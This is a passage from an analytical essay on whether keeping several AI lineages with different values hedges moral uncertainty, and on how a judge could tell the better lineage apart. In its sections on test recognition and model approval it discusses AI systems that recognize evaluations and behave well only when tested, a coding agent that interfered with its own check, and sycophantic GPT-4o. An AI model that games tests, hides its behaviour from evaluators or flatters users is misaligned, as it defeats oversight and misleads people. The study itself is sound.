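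Even then, the shared project might not be good. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space empty. They might also prefer a narrower coalition. Someone who values national benefit 100 times as much as universal benefit would rather make a deal with a billion fellow nationals than with ten billion people worldwide. And if people spend fixed fractions of their wealth on private and shared goods whatever the price, as they seem roughly to do today, coordination won't raise shared spending.

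### Champions and destroyers

Some of the benefits of diversity come through argument. Forethought expects that a sole ruler might be surrounded only by flatterers, and that tens or hundreds of powerholders who disagree would reflect better. A powerholder with rare values might also work out the best case for them and persuade others. For instance, if most people cared only about conscious experience, such a powerholder might show them another kind of good that they would accept after thinking about it.

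A champion's own share of resources doesn't have to grow for this to work. The other powerholders keep their resources but use them differently, much as one family of coding agents in the earlier experiments improved by studying another. No judge moves resources among the parties, but each powerholder has to tell for itself whether an idea is a real insight or just a persuasive argument.

Forethought argues that the benefit of having more champions is limited, because a single "superreflector" could find the same insights alone. A superreflector is a powerholder who instructs AI systems to search through every known value system and millions of new ones. If between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, increasing the number of powerholders beyond about 10,000 would add little to the benefit from champions.

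Diversity also raises the chance of including a destroyer, someone willing and able to ruin the future for everyone. Forethought's examples include a person who starts a wasteful race to occupy space, and one who threatens to trigger the decay of the vacuum in order to extort concessions. If a fraction d of people are destroyers and a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, the formula becomes:

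expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

With the same numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals as before, and one destroyer per million people, the expected value is still about 0.45 with 100,000 powerholders, but it falls to 0.18 with a million. Forethought's guesses for d, the share of destroyers, range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and averaging over them makes 10,000 powerholders the best number in this version of the model. Forethought gives the destroyer problem less weight than the benefits, because it doubts that one person could do so much damage and expects others to demand safeguards. Together, its models put the best number between 10,000 and a million, but Forethought guesses the true figure is higher, partly because the models leave out other reasons to oppose concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

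These figures describe human powerholders who differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought warns that its results are very sensitive to its guesses, and that the members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike than that. Nobody has made comparable estimates for AI lineages. They might be less varied than people because developers train them on much of the same text, or more varied because developers can choose their values deliberately. If each of ten lineages had a one-in-10,000 chance of being good and the same chance of being a rival, the model would give an expected value of about 0.001. If both chances were one in ten, it would give 0.45. Ten lineages are therefore enough only if somebody can aim at good values fairly well.

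### Agents that check one another

Another reason for diversity is that AI systems with different values might restrain each other. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make this argument for "agentic neurodivergence", the deliberate design of agents that pursue different objectives. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a summary from King's College London, one of the researchers' universities, describes an ecosystem in which no system dominates and, if one starts to cause harm, others can counterbalance it.

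The theoretical part of the argument starts from Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues construct an AI agent whose behaviour settles down only if a given program stops, so no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether its behaviour will settle down. They conclude that nobody can guarantee alignment. But the proof shows only that no single method works for all agents. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent, built to be easy to analyse, will behave well.

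The researchers staged ten debates on ethical topics such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. They gave the models different roles, such as putting humans first or balancing the environment against the economy. "Red agents" then used provocative arguments to try to disrupt any emerging agreement. One set of debates used models that the researchers classed as proprietary, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and LLaMA, and a human expert acted as the red agent. The other set used open models, many of them small, and two of these, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as red agents.

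In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues detected changes of opinion with a score that combined changes in a comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. By this measure, the open models changed their opinions often and the proprietary models seldom did. The open models' comments also formed more than twelve clusters of similar meaning, while the proprietary models' comments formed at most five. The researchers interpret the greater variety as resilience, because it makes the group less likely to converge on a single harmful opinion.

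The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the two sets of debates differed in their models, the number of red agents and whether those agents were human. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that having two red agents probably explains some of the extra variation. ChatGPT labelled the comments for risk, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of the automatic measurements.

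Being easy to influence could also be a weakness. King's College London says commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. An open model that a good argument can correct might be swayed as easily by a bad one, and the red agents in these debates argued for extreme positions. The experiment provides some evidence that provocateurs can keep a group from settling on one opinion, but its published measures all concern what the models wrote, and none shows one agent stopping another from causing harm.

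Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue that if agents' objectives are independent, the chance of every agent becoming harmful falls exponentially with the number of agents. If each of ten agents has a 50% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them do is about 0.001, but the chance that at least one does is about 0.999. More agents therefore make the world safer only if the good ones can restrain the harmful ones. If a single harmful agent can do irreversible damage, it is what Forethought calls a destroyer, and adding agents raises the danger. The objectives may not be independent either, since the researchers suggest that shared biases in training data could explain why the models' ethical profiles were so similar.

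### Whether a referee is a judge

Trade can replace a judge only if the good lineage keeps its share. MacAskill sees no reason to expect people with the correct moral views to be more likely to win a contest of force, and thinks the future would probably have little value if force decided it. Even peaceful competition could shrink the good lineage's share if others grew faster. In a forum discussion connected with *How to make the future better*, one commenter also worries that competition in a decentralized world could derail philosophical progress. Trade also can't help a lineage that has nothing left to offer, or that wants exactly what all the others want.

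Deals also need enforcement, and somebody has to prevent threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with the correct values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people like Alice. If bad things count for more than good ones, threats carried out with even a small fraction of all resources could cancel most of the value of the future.

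A referee could meet these needs without ranking anyone's values. For example, a court could protect property, enforce contracts and punish threats. Such a court wouldn't count as a judge under the earlier test, because its rulings would stay the same if a different lineage were the good one but all ten wanted the same things as before. The results of an auction held under its rules would stay the same too. Yet if the other nine are easygoers, the good lineage ends up with nearly all the distant resources. Its share can grow simply because it wants more and the others are happy to sell, so growth doesn't always have to track goodness for the hedge to work.

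A referee still has to distinguish trade from extortion, which can be difficult. Bob paying a shopkeeper to free a caged bird is ordinary trade, but it is closer to extortion if the shopkeeper caged the bird only so that Bob would pay. To tell the difference, the referee has to know what the shopkeeper would have done without Bob, but not how much a bird's freedom matters. The referee would also have to stop a destroyer, however sincere the destroyer's values were. Stopping the destroyer overrides a value system, but the referee would do it even if those values were right, so it isn't judging which values are best.

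Taxation is a less clear case, because a government that funds whichever shared projects win the most votes gives some values more resources than others. The government becomes a judge if voters tend to choose better projects because they are better. If they vote mainly to show loyalty to their group, which Forethought considers a real danger, the government shifts influence without identifying which projects are better. A majority could also ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously, and the minority could then no longer buy it at any price. A referee would have to prevent such bans as well as enforce deals.

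Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts ironclad, which would remove much of the need for trust between lineages. It is less sure that all the lineages would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Hanson's worry about central power also applies, because a court strong enough to enforce a contract against the largest lineage could probably take that lineage's property.

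## What it takes to recognize the better lineage

The earlier examples assumed that the fair judge was right half the time and today's best guess 30% of the time. To do better than a guess, any judge needs a standard of goodness and some evidence of which lineage meets it.

### Ten lineages and ten standards

To recognize the better lineage, a judge needs a standard that doesn't come from the lineages themselves. If each of the ten scored them all by its own values, each would probably put itself first, and the votes would cancel out. Their second choices might be more informative, but they would mainly show which lineage the others find easiest to live with. Nine lineages with worthless values would have no particular reason to favour the one whose values are not worthless. However, a judge who already had a complete standard would have little moral uncertainty left to hedge against.

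In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks a similar question about how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice doesn't understand. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad approaches, trying to settle the issue alone and trying to work out which expert is more reliable. Both papers consider the first very unpromising, because training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about reliability: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their ratings and credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

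Most of these would be less useful for judging lineages. A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are, and an AI lineage could be a very skilled debater. As for bias, he cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use such a difference when only one expert has something to gain, but every lineage gains resources if the judge prefers it.

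Counting opinions helps only if the opinions are partly independent. Suppose a lineage endorses a true moral claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by about 1,000. If nine of the lineages just repeat what the first one says, the ten endorsements only double the odds. Goldman shows that a follower who sometimes disagrees with a guru also adds nothing, provided the follower is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so ten lineages that agree about ethics might amount to only one or two independent opinions. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right,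 a judge would want some reason to think that the tenth lineage had done more than absorb the opinions of the other nine.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for deciding which experts to trust. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees somebody get many such predictions right can trust the next one without learning any astronomy. Experts with good records can then vouch for others whose records the novice hasn't checked.

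Moral questions don't seem to allow the kind of check that an eclipse provides for an astronomer's prediction. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi described this as the credentials problem for moral expertise. Only non-experts need a moral expert's advice, but they can't tell whether it is correct, so they can't identify an expert. Cholbi also considers requiring that true experts want to follow their own advice, but this gives the non-expert no usable test. An AI system might likewise give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to act on it. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi argues that nobody can be a moral expert, or advise others as one, without knowing moral theory. If so, a judge might have to know which theory is right before it could identify the expert lineage.

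Some philosophers reply that moral advice gets feedback, because people's lives change for better or worse when they follow it. A judge could look at how people fare under each lineage's influence. But the judge would need to know which changes are improvements, and a lineage might do most of its good or harm to beings who can't report it, such as animals or people not yet born.

Another reply is that some moral questions are easy. Someone who cannot compare a huge population with a small, happier one can still recognize pointless cruelty, and can rule out some lineages on that basis. Suppose easy cases eliminate five of the nine bad lineages and never the good one. A random pick from the remaining five is then right 20% of the time, which is twice the rate of picking at random from all ten but worse than today's best guess. To reach the fair judge's 50%, easy cases would have to eliminate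 eight of the nine.

### Evidence that can tell them apart

A judge cannot use even a perfect standard if everything the judge can observe would be the same whichever lineage met it. Learning theorists, who study mathematically how well a learner can do with given information, call this kind of problem partial monitoring. In each round, the learner picks an option without knowing the state of the world. The option and the state together determine a loss and a signal, and the learner sees only the signal. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by picking the best single option in every round.

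How fast regret grows depends on what the signals reveal:

- If sensible choices already produce signals that separate the best options, regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T.
- If the learner must spend rounds on tests that are never the best choice in themselves, regret grows roughly with T^(2/3).
- If no combination of options produces signals that could show which of two contenders is better, regret grows in proportion to T.

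Ignoring constants, these come to 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 over a million rounds. In the last case, the learner's millionth choice can be as poorly informed as its first.

Suppose good lineages keep 95% of their promises and bad ones keep 90%. A judge who starts with even odds would have to check about 275 of a good lineage's promises, on average, to become 99% sure that it was good. If bad lineages also keep 95% of their promises, the odds will still be even after the judge has checked a million.

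Several kinds of behaviour might leave more useful traces, and treatment of the weak is probably the most promising. Any lineage that wants resources has selfish reasons to be decent to those who can repay or punish it, so the judge learns more from how it treats those who can do neither. These might include animals on its land or obsolete AI systems.

A judge can learn only so much from whether a lineage keeps its promises, because any lineage that hopes to trade again has a reason to keep them. The judge would learn most from promises that the lineage could secretly break once for a large gain. Even a lineage that kept every promise, and so was an excellent partner for moral trade, might not be the one the judge is looking for, because it might spend its resources on something worthless.

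A lineage with good values should presumably also change its mind when shown a mistake and hold firm when flattered or badgered. A judge could test this by presenting it with a sound argument and an equally polished bad one, then comparing its responses. Counting changes of mind, as the researchers did in the debates described earlier, wouldn't be enough, because the judge has to know which argument is sound.

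The differences that matter most may not show up until it is too late. Forethought's bodhisattvas and rivals both want distant galaxies but differ over what to do with them. Before either has a galaxy, they may treat their neighbours equally well and keep their promises equally often. The judge could ask each about its plans, but a rival could easily copy a bodhisattva's answers.

### The highest score is usually too high

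Suppose the judge does find a test that measures goodness with some error. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the optimizer's curse. An option can rank first because it is good or because measurement error raised its estimate, and error has usually raised the winner's estimate at least a little.

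If ten lineages all have a true quality of 50, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 10, the highest score will average about 65. The judge will seem to have found an outstanding lineage even though all ten are equally good. In the table below, the lineages' true quality varies, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the test's error is unchanged.

| Lineages tested | Average top score | True quality of the top scorer | True quality of the best lineage |
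|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 53 | 58 |
| 100 | 78 | 56 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 57 | 66 |

Testing more lineages finds slightly better ones, but the amount by which the top score exaggerates a lineage's quality grows faster than the improvement, from 14 points with ten lineages to 29 points with 1,000. The top scorer is still the best choice, because every lineage's score is equally prone to error. But a judge who trusts its score may give it far more power than it deserves. The usual correction is to move every score towards the average, in this case keeping only a fifth of its distance from the average, so a score of 67 becomes about 53. To do this, the judge needs to know roughly how much lineages really differ.

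The judge may also choose the wrong lineage when some are harder to measure than others. Suppose a lineage of quality 50 competes with one of quality 55. If both scores have an error of 2, the worse lineage scores higher about 4% of the time. If the error for the worse lineage rises to 20, that becomes about 40%. A judge that ignores this will tend to favour strange or secretive lineages because it knows less about them.

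The same arithmetic can provide a value for a, the chance that the judge picks the good lineage, to replace the assumed one. Suppose the good lineage has a quality of 60, the other nine have a quality of 50, and each test has an error of 10. The good lineage then scores highest on a single test about 34% of the time, barely better than today's best guess. A judge who averaged four tests with independent errors would be right about 67% of the time. If that judge could move 80% of all resources, the good lineage's expected share would be 0.56, compared with 0.29 after a single test. However, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the tests share, such as a tendency to give higher scores to lineages that talk well about ethics.

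### Candidates that recognize a test

Errors are not always accidental. The coding agent, for example, got full marks by interfering with its check. A lineage that detects when it is being tested can behave well during the test and differently elsewhere.

Developers already face this problem with single models, some of which show signs of recognizing evaluations. When such a model behaves well in a test, its developer can't be sure whether it has good values or only noticed that it was being tested.

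A judge of lineages has a harder task than a developer checking a model. The developer only needs to know whether the model pursues the intended goals, while the judge also has to decide whether those goals were the right ones.

A bad lineage can be much harder to identify if it recognizes when it is being tested. In the earlier example of promises, suppose a bad lineage recognizes 90% of the judge's tests and behaves in those exactly as a good lineage would. It then keeps 94.5% of the promises the judge sees, compared with 95% for a good lineage, and the judge needs about 18,500 promises instead of 275 to tell them apart. If the bad lineage recognizes every test, the judge can't distinguish it from a good one with any number of promises.

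A judge could instead use records of ordinary work, or design tests that look just like ordinary work. A lineage that was never sure whether anyone was watching might behave well all the time. But it would eventually learn that it had won control of most resources, and it might then have no reason to keep pretending. To test what it would do then, the judge would have to make it believe that it had already won.

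### Christiano's test for a good successor

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He uses "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that tries to do what its operators want. He considers an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He describes a thought experiment in which the candidate AIs don't know they are being tested.

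This is a demanding standard. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. In the ten-lineage example, where only one lineage is worth anything, a judge would have to be over 90% sure of its choice before giving everything to the lineage it chose, but the fair judge is only 50% sure.

Christiano thinks sympathy is a poor guide to which AIs would qualify. He finds it just as realistic to compare AIs to corporations as to humanity's children, which is how people often think of them when they expect to be happy with whatever AIs do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange analogue of profit. An AI might deserve kind treatment even if giving it what it wants would be terrible. Developers will also be able to optimize AIs to seem sympathetic. An AI like the automated PepsiCo could then seem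 more human than humans, and people who doubted it would look like moral monsters.

Still, Christiano believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He finds the golden rule compelling even when the people he helps can offer nothing in return, and he has similar intuitions about aliens. Humans' relationship to an unaligned AI might be much like their relationship to aliens, except that humans existed first.

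The thought experiment begins with a deliberately implausible way to build an AI. We simulate an Earth, restarting it as often as needed, until evolution produces a civilization. When that civilization is slightly less mature than ours, we show its people the real world and hand over control. Because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, they could soon overtake us and would probably face less risk of extinction. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and receive a new one from its simulators. Christiano thinks this would be much better than each accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

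Mean civilizations would exploit such an arrangement by keeping their own planet and taking another. So the simulators test for niceness first, and give control only to a civilization that would itself hand control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction. To save computing power, the simulators could simulate many individuals and small groups facing the relevant decisions. Christiano suggests that for a world like ours, they might never need a population of more than 100,000. If only one civilization in ten passed, the search would take ten times as much computing.

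The simulated people need a convincing history and sky to believe the decision is real. Christiano argues that we might be simulated too, which gives even a self-interested civilization a reason to be nice. Niceness may be its way out of somebody else's simulation. He calls the whole plan insane, and concedes that the argument depends on how well the simulators can judge intentions and on whether a civilization could look nice and defect later.

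The simulators in this plan don't need a complete moral theory to recognize a good successor, because they look for a single policy, which they follow themselves. Christiano has a weak intuition that a civilization's moral value doesn't depend on small details, such as whether its planets are 10% smaller than ours, so a nice civilization with a history like ours would probably be a good successor. However, a civilization might be perfectly fair to aliens and still do little of value with its galaxies.

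One commenter pointed out that generosity alone would be a bad sign, because giving our world to a civilization that would hand control to anyone would be like giving it to a random successor. The simulators must therefore look for civilizations that test their own successors for the same trait, and so on down the chain. They also can't simulate everything a candidate would do, because the candidate's own simulations would need too much computing. They would have to predict some of its behaviour, which the commenter thought might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more optimistic. He replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also observe the candidates under many conditions, and could probably recruit some of them to explain how their civilization makes decisions.

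Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer to build an aligned one. His main reason is option value, since people with an aligned AI can think for longer before doing anything irreversible and can still hand over control later if that seems right. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that we lose by building it instead of an aligned one, but thought that further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90%. This uncertainty makes time to think very valuable. He treats building a good successor as a backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult.

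Christiano's argument, like the argument for preserving wild land, is about keeping options open, but it relies on a single obedient AI rather than ten lineages with different values. If that AI could build any of the ten on request, society wouldn't need to keep them all running. The remaining reasons for a diversity hedge would be that running lineages provide evidence, or that whoever commands the AI might choose badly.

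### Whether a judge could have designed the best values

If keeping diverse lineages as a hedge requires a later judge, the diversity seems either unnecessary or useless. A judge who can pick out the best values among ten lineages could perhaps have written those values down at the start, in which case one lineage would have been enough. If the judge can't pick them out, keeping the other nine lineages won't help.

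An obvious reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A drug company's assay can show that a plant extract works even if no chemist could have invented the molecule. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks this is generally true of philosophy too, since it is easier to know that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. If so, human philosophers could train AIs somewhat better than themselves, those AIs could assess the next generation, and so on. The assessors would grade the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail if equally good reasoning can lead to different conclusions, so that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally competent. It would also fail if, at some level, recognizing good philosophy stopped being easier than doing it. Fin Moorhouse, the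 interviewer in a Forethought podcast, was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

Another reply is that the designer, who is right with probability q, has only today's evidence. The judge has also seen what the lineages did, so a can be higher than q. A constitution that looks wise on paper may produce a lineage that treats its weaker neighbours badly, and people might learn this only by running it. This seems to answer the dilemma well, but it gives the lineages a more limited role. Once the judge understands why one lineage is better, it may be able to design an even better one. The ten lineages would then have been valuable as experiments, and small experiments might have been enough.

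In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gives a reason to doubt that checking is easier in this case. Dai argues that mathematicians can settle a dispute by producing a proof, with perhaps a few more rounds to find and fix flaws. In philosophy, people answer arguments with counterarguments and then answer those, and possibly no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can keep editing its output. If it solves a problem, it will eventually print the right answer and stop editing, but no observer can tell whether the current answer is the final one.

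Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in light of past ideas. Dai sees no reason to be confident that we could avoid disaster by training an AI to evaluate arguments and then searching for the one it rates most highly, since this leaves out the rest of the process. The search would also suffer badly from the optimizer's curse, because among millions of arguments the top-rated one might well be the one that best exploited the evaluator's mistakes. Training an AI to propose ideas and improve its methods would be difficult, because there are few examples of new philosophical ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's head.

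These points count more against checking philosophical arguments than against learning from how lineages behave. A judge can observe that a lineage breaks promises or neglects the weak whether or not philosophers ever agree, but can't learn by observation how to weigh such faults against each other or what a galaxy should be used for.

Bentham's Bulldog describes Carl Shulman's idea for a possible way around the lack of a direct check on philosophical answers. Developers would build many AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. This could fail if ethics depends on starting intuitions that success in mathematics does not test. Bentham's Bulldog still thinks there is about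 a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for optimism is that humans already seem to have some philosophical knowledge that nobody can verify directly, although evolution never selected for it.

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human thinkers. Dai replied that the models might all fail on classes of problems that nobody had thought to test. Like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru, the models' agreement would be weak evidence if they were likely to share the same mistakes.

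Dai would therefore rather wait than rely on today's philosophical intuitions. In the comments on the forum post *Reminder*, Dai asks whether we would advise people of a thousand years ago to lock in their basic assumptions about how to reason, and if not, why we shouldn't wait another thousand years ourselves. Future tools might show us what we would conclude from each set of assumptions after a century of thought. Another commenter answers that reasoning never finishes unless people commit to some assumptions, and that people can legitimately trust some present intuitions more than a long process of AI-assisted reflection. A judge who agrees with Dai may never feel ready to choose, and the lineages' shares might change a great deal while the judge waits.

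## Humans as the judge

Many people would want humans to decide which AI lineage deserves more influence. Some would add that human approval is what makes a lineage's values good, usually meaning the approval people would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. On that view, a human judge can go wrong only by learning too little or thinking badly. Others believe that what is good doesn't depend on anyone's approval. For them, human judgement is a way of finding out what is good, and its record is mixed. Aristotle, for example, thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Both views favour careful judgement over hasty judgement.

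Another reason to have humans judge is that they do not start as one of the candidates, whereas each AI lineage would probably rank itself first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgements, at least at first.

### Deliberating before committing

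MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity hold a "long reflection" before making any irreversible decision about the far future. Ord writes in *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, that this reflection begins once humanity is safe from existential catastrophe and can take its time to "reflect upon what we truly desire". Suggestions for how long it might take, collected in the EA Forum entry *Long reflection*, range from centuries to millions of years.

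MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) generalizes the idea. A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go. In the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he defines it more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

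That target is hard to reach with the ten lineages. Suppose the best feasible outcome is for the good lineage to control everything, and that value is proportional to its share. A judge who can move 80% of all resources then has to be right at least 60% of the time to reach a viatopia. The fair judge from earlier, who is right half the time, achieves only 0.42 of the best feasible value.

MacAskill gives a provisional list of ten features that a viatopia might have. They would help a judge of lineages in different ways:

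| Feature | Main use to a judge |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Gives people time to deliberate |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | Recognition, through better evidence about what lineages do |
| Coordination to avoid war and similar competition | Keeps the lineages and the judge in existence |
| Ability to gain from trade | Pays off even if nobody judges |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Gives the judge time |
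| Keeping many futures possible | Leaves the judge something to choose |
| People able and motivated to reflect on their values | Recognition |
| Collective deliberation in which better arguments win | Recognition |
| Decision-making that helps people realize what they value | Amplification |
| Enough stability to protect these structures | Stops others from overturning the judge |

So only three of the ten mainly serve recognition. One of these three, deliberation in which better arguments win, is most of what a human judge would need, but the essay postpones the question of how to build it. One reader doubted that anyone could, commenting that if "we" were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it, and that even the more enlightened among us don't agree on much.

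### Objections to a long reflection

Robin Hanson objects to the long reflection in his 2021 post, *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. In excerpts reproduced in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that are no longer practical to undo. Preventing this for centuries, he argues, would take something like a world government. People would get used to a static world of debate and might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

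A commenter replied that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than the future Hanson describes in his book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human brains compete with few constraints. Hanson answered that he would prefer that competition to an eternal reflection. So people with different values may disagree about whether to hold a long reflection, and nobody could use the reflection to settle that disagreement beforehand.

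The EA Forum entry also reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, before the reflection that is supposed to inform those decisions. With AI lineages, for example, people might have to give one coalition of lineages a great deal of power to make the world safe enough to compare them all.

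Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could keep a reflection going for 10,000 years without harm, and suggests that moral philosophy may need to happen in real situations. The forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, commerce and scarcity have historically punished people who ignored the facts. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because believers stigmatize everyone else. And if the economy stopped growing, people could get more only at one another's expense, which would give them a reason to argue on moral grounds that they deserved more.

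The post concedes that competition doesn't reveal moral truths directly, but argues that practical problems train habits of careful thought, which people can then apply to ethics. This seems plausible, although the evidence is a few examples, such as Japan's centuries of isolation, which apparently led to no great advance. A diversity hedge would partly meet the objection, because the lineages would keep acting in the world while people deliberated. The drawback is that their shares would also keep changing.

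MacAskill would also let people judge societies by moving between them. In *What We Owe the Future*, he counts migration as some evidence that the destination is better for those who moved. The post replies that a society can be pleasant because it lives off others. One that raised no children and relied on migrants from a slightly less happy neighbour would look better than the neighbour, but couldn't exist without it. Similarly, people might flock to an AI lineage that treated its own users very well at the expense of everyone else. MacAskill also suggests limits on how populous any one country may become, which could stop people from moving to the best one.

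MacAskill now thinks that a period of reflection might not need to last long in calendar time, because superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking. This would greatly weaken objections about centuries of stagnation. But people would then depend heavily on AI systems while judging AI systems, so it matters how reliable human judgement remains in conversation with them.

### A model that users liked too much

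In April 2025, OpenAI relied on user approval when choosing between two versions of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made the wrong choice.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too much.

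Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to decide whether these vague doubts justified holding back the update, and it released the update because users had seemed to like it.

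The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release if the model behaves badly, even when the A/B tests look good.

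The process had used user approval twice, as a reward in training and as a test before release, so the test probably shared the bias that the training had exploited. If so, collecting more ratings would have made the mistake more likely. Suppose one lineage is 2 points worse than another, but flattery adds 3 points to every rating it gets, and each user's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one user rates each lineage, the worse one scores higher about 53% of the time. With 100 ratings each, this rises to 76%, and with 10,000 it is practically certain.

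The episode is somewhat reassuring because wider use exposed the problem within days and OpenAI could still reverse its choice. It doesn't show how good the expert testers generally are. We know about their doubts because this release went badly, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

### Flattery and persuasion in experiments

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy was common well beyond GPT-4o. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how sycophancy affects users.

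In some of the experiments, participants read about a conflict and then read an AI's response to it. The most realistic one, which Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes in detail, had 800 participants. Each recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. Compared with people who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the approving one:

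- felt 25% more in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends
- rated the responses 9% higher in quality
- had 8% more trust in the model's competence and 9% more in its morality
- were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions

The finding about moral trust matters most for a judge of lineages, because participants placed more moral trust in the flattering model than in the other version. They called both versions "objective" or "fair" about equally often. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, participants who knew that a response came from an AI were just as susceptible.

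However, there was no neutral version, so some of the preference for the approving model may just be dislike of a model that kept finding fault. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some participants may have been correct to feel more confident. The experiments in which people read about someone else's conflict are clearer on this point, because Reddit users had already judged that person to be in the wrong. The approving response still made participants more inclined to take that person's side.

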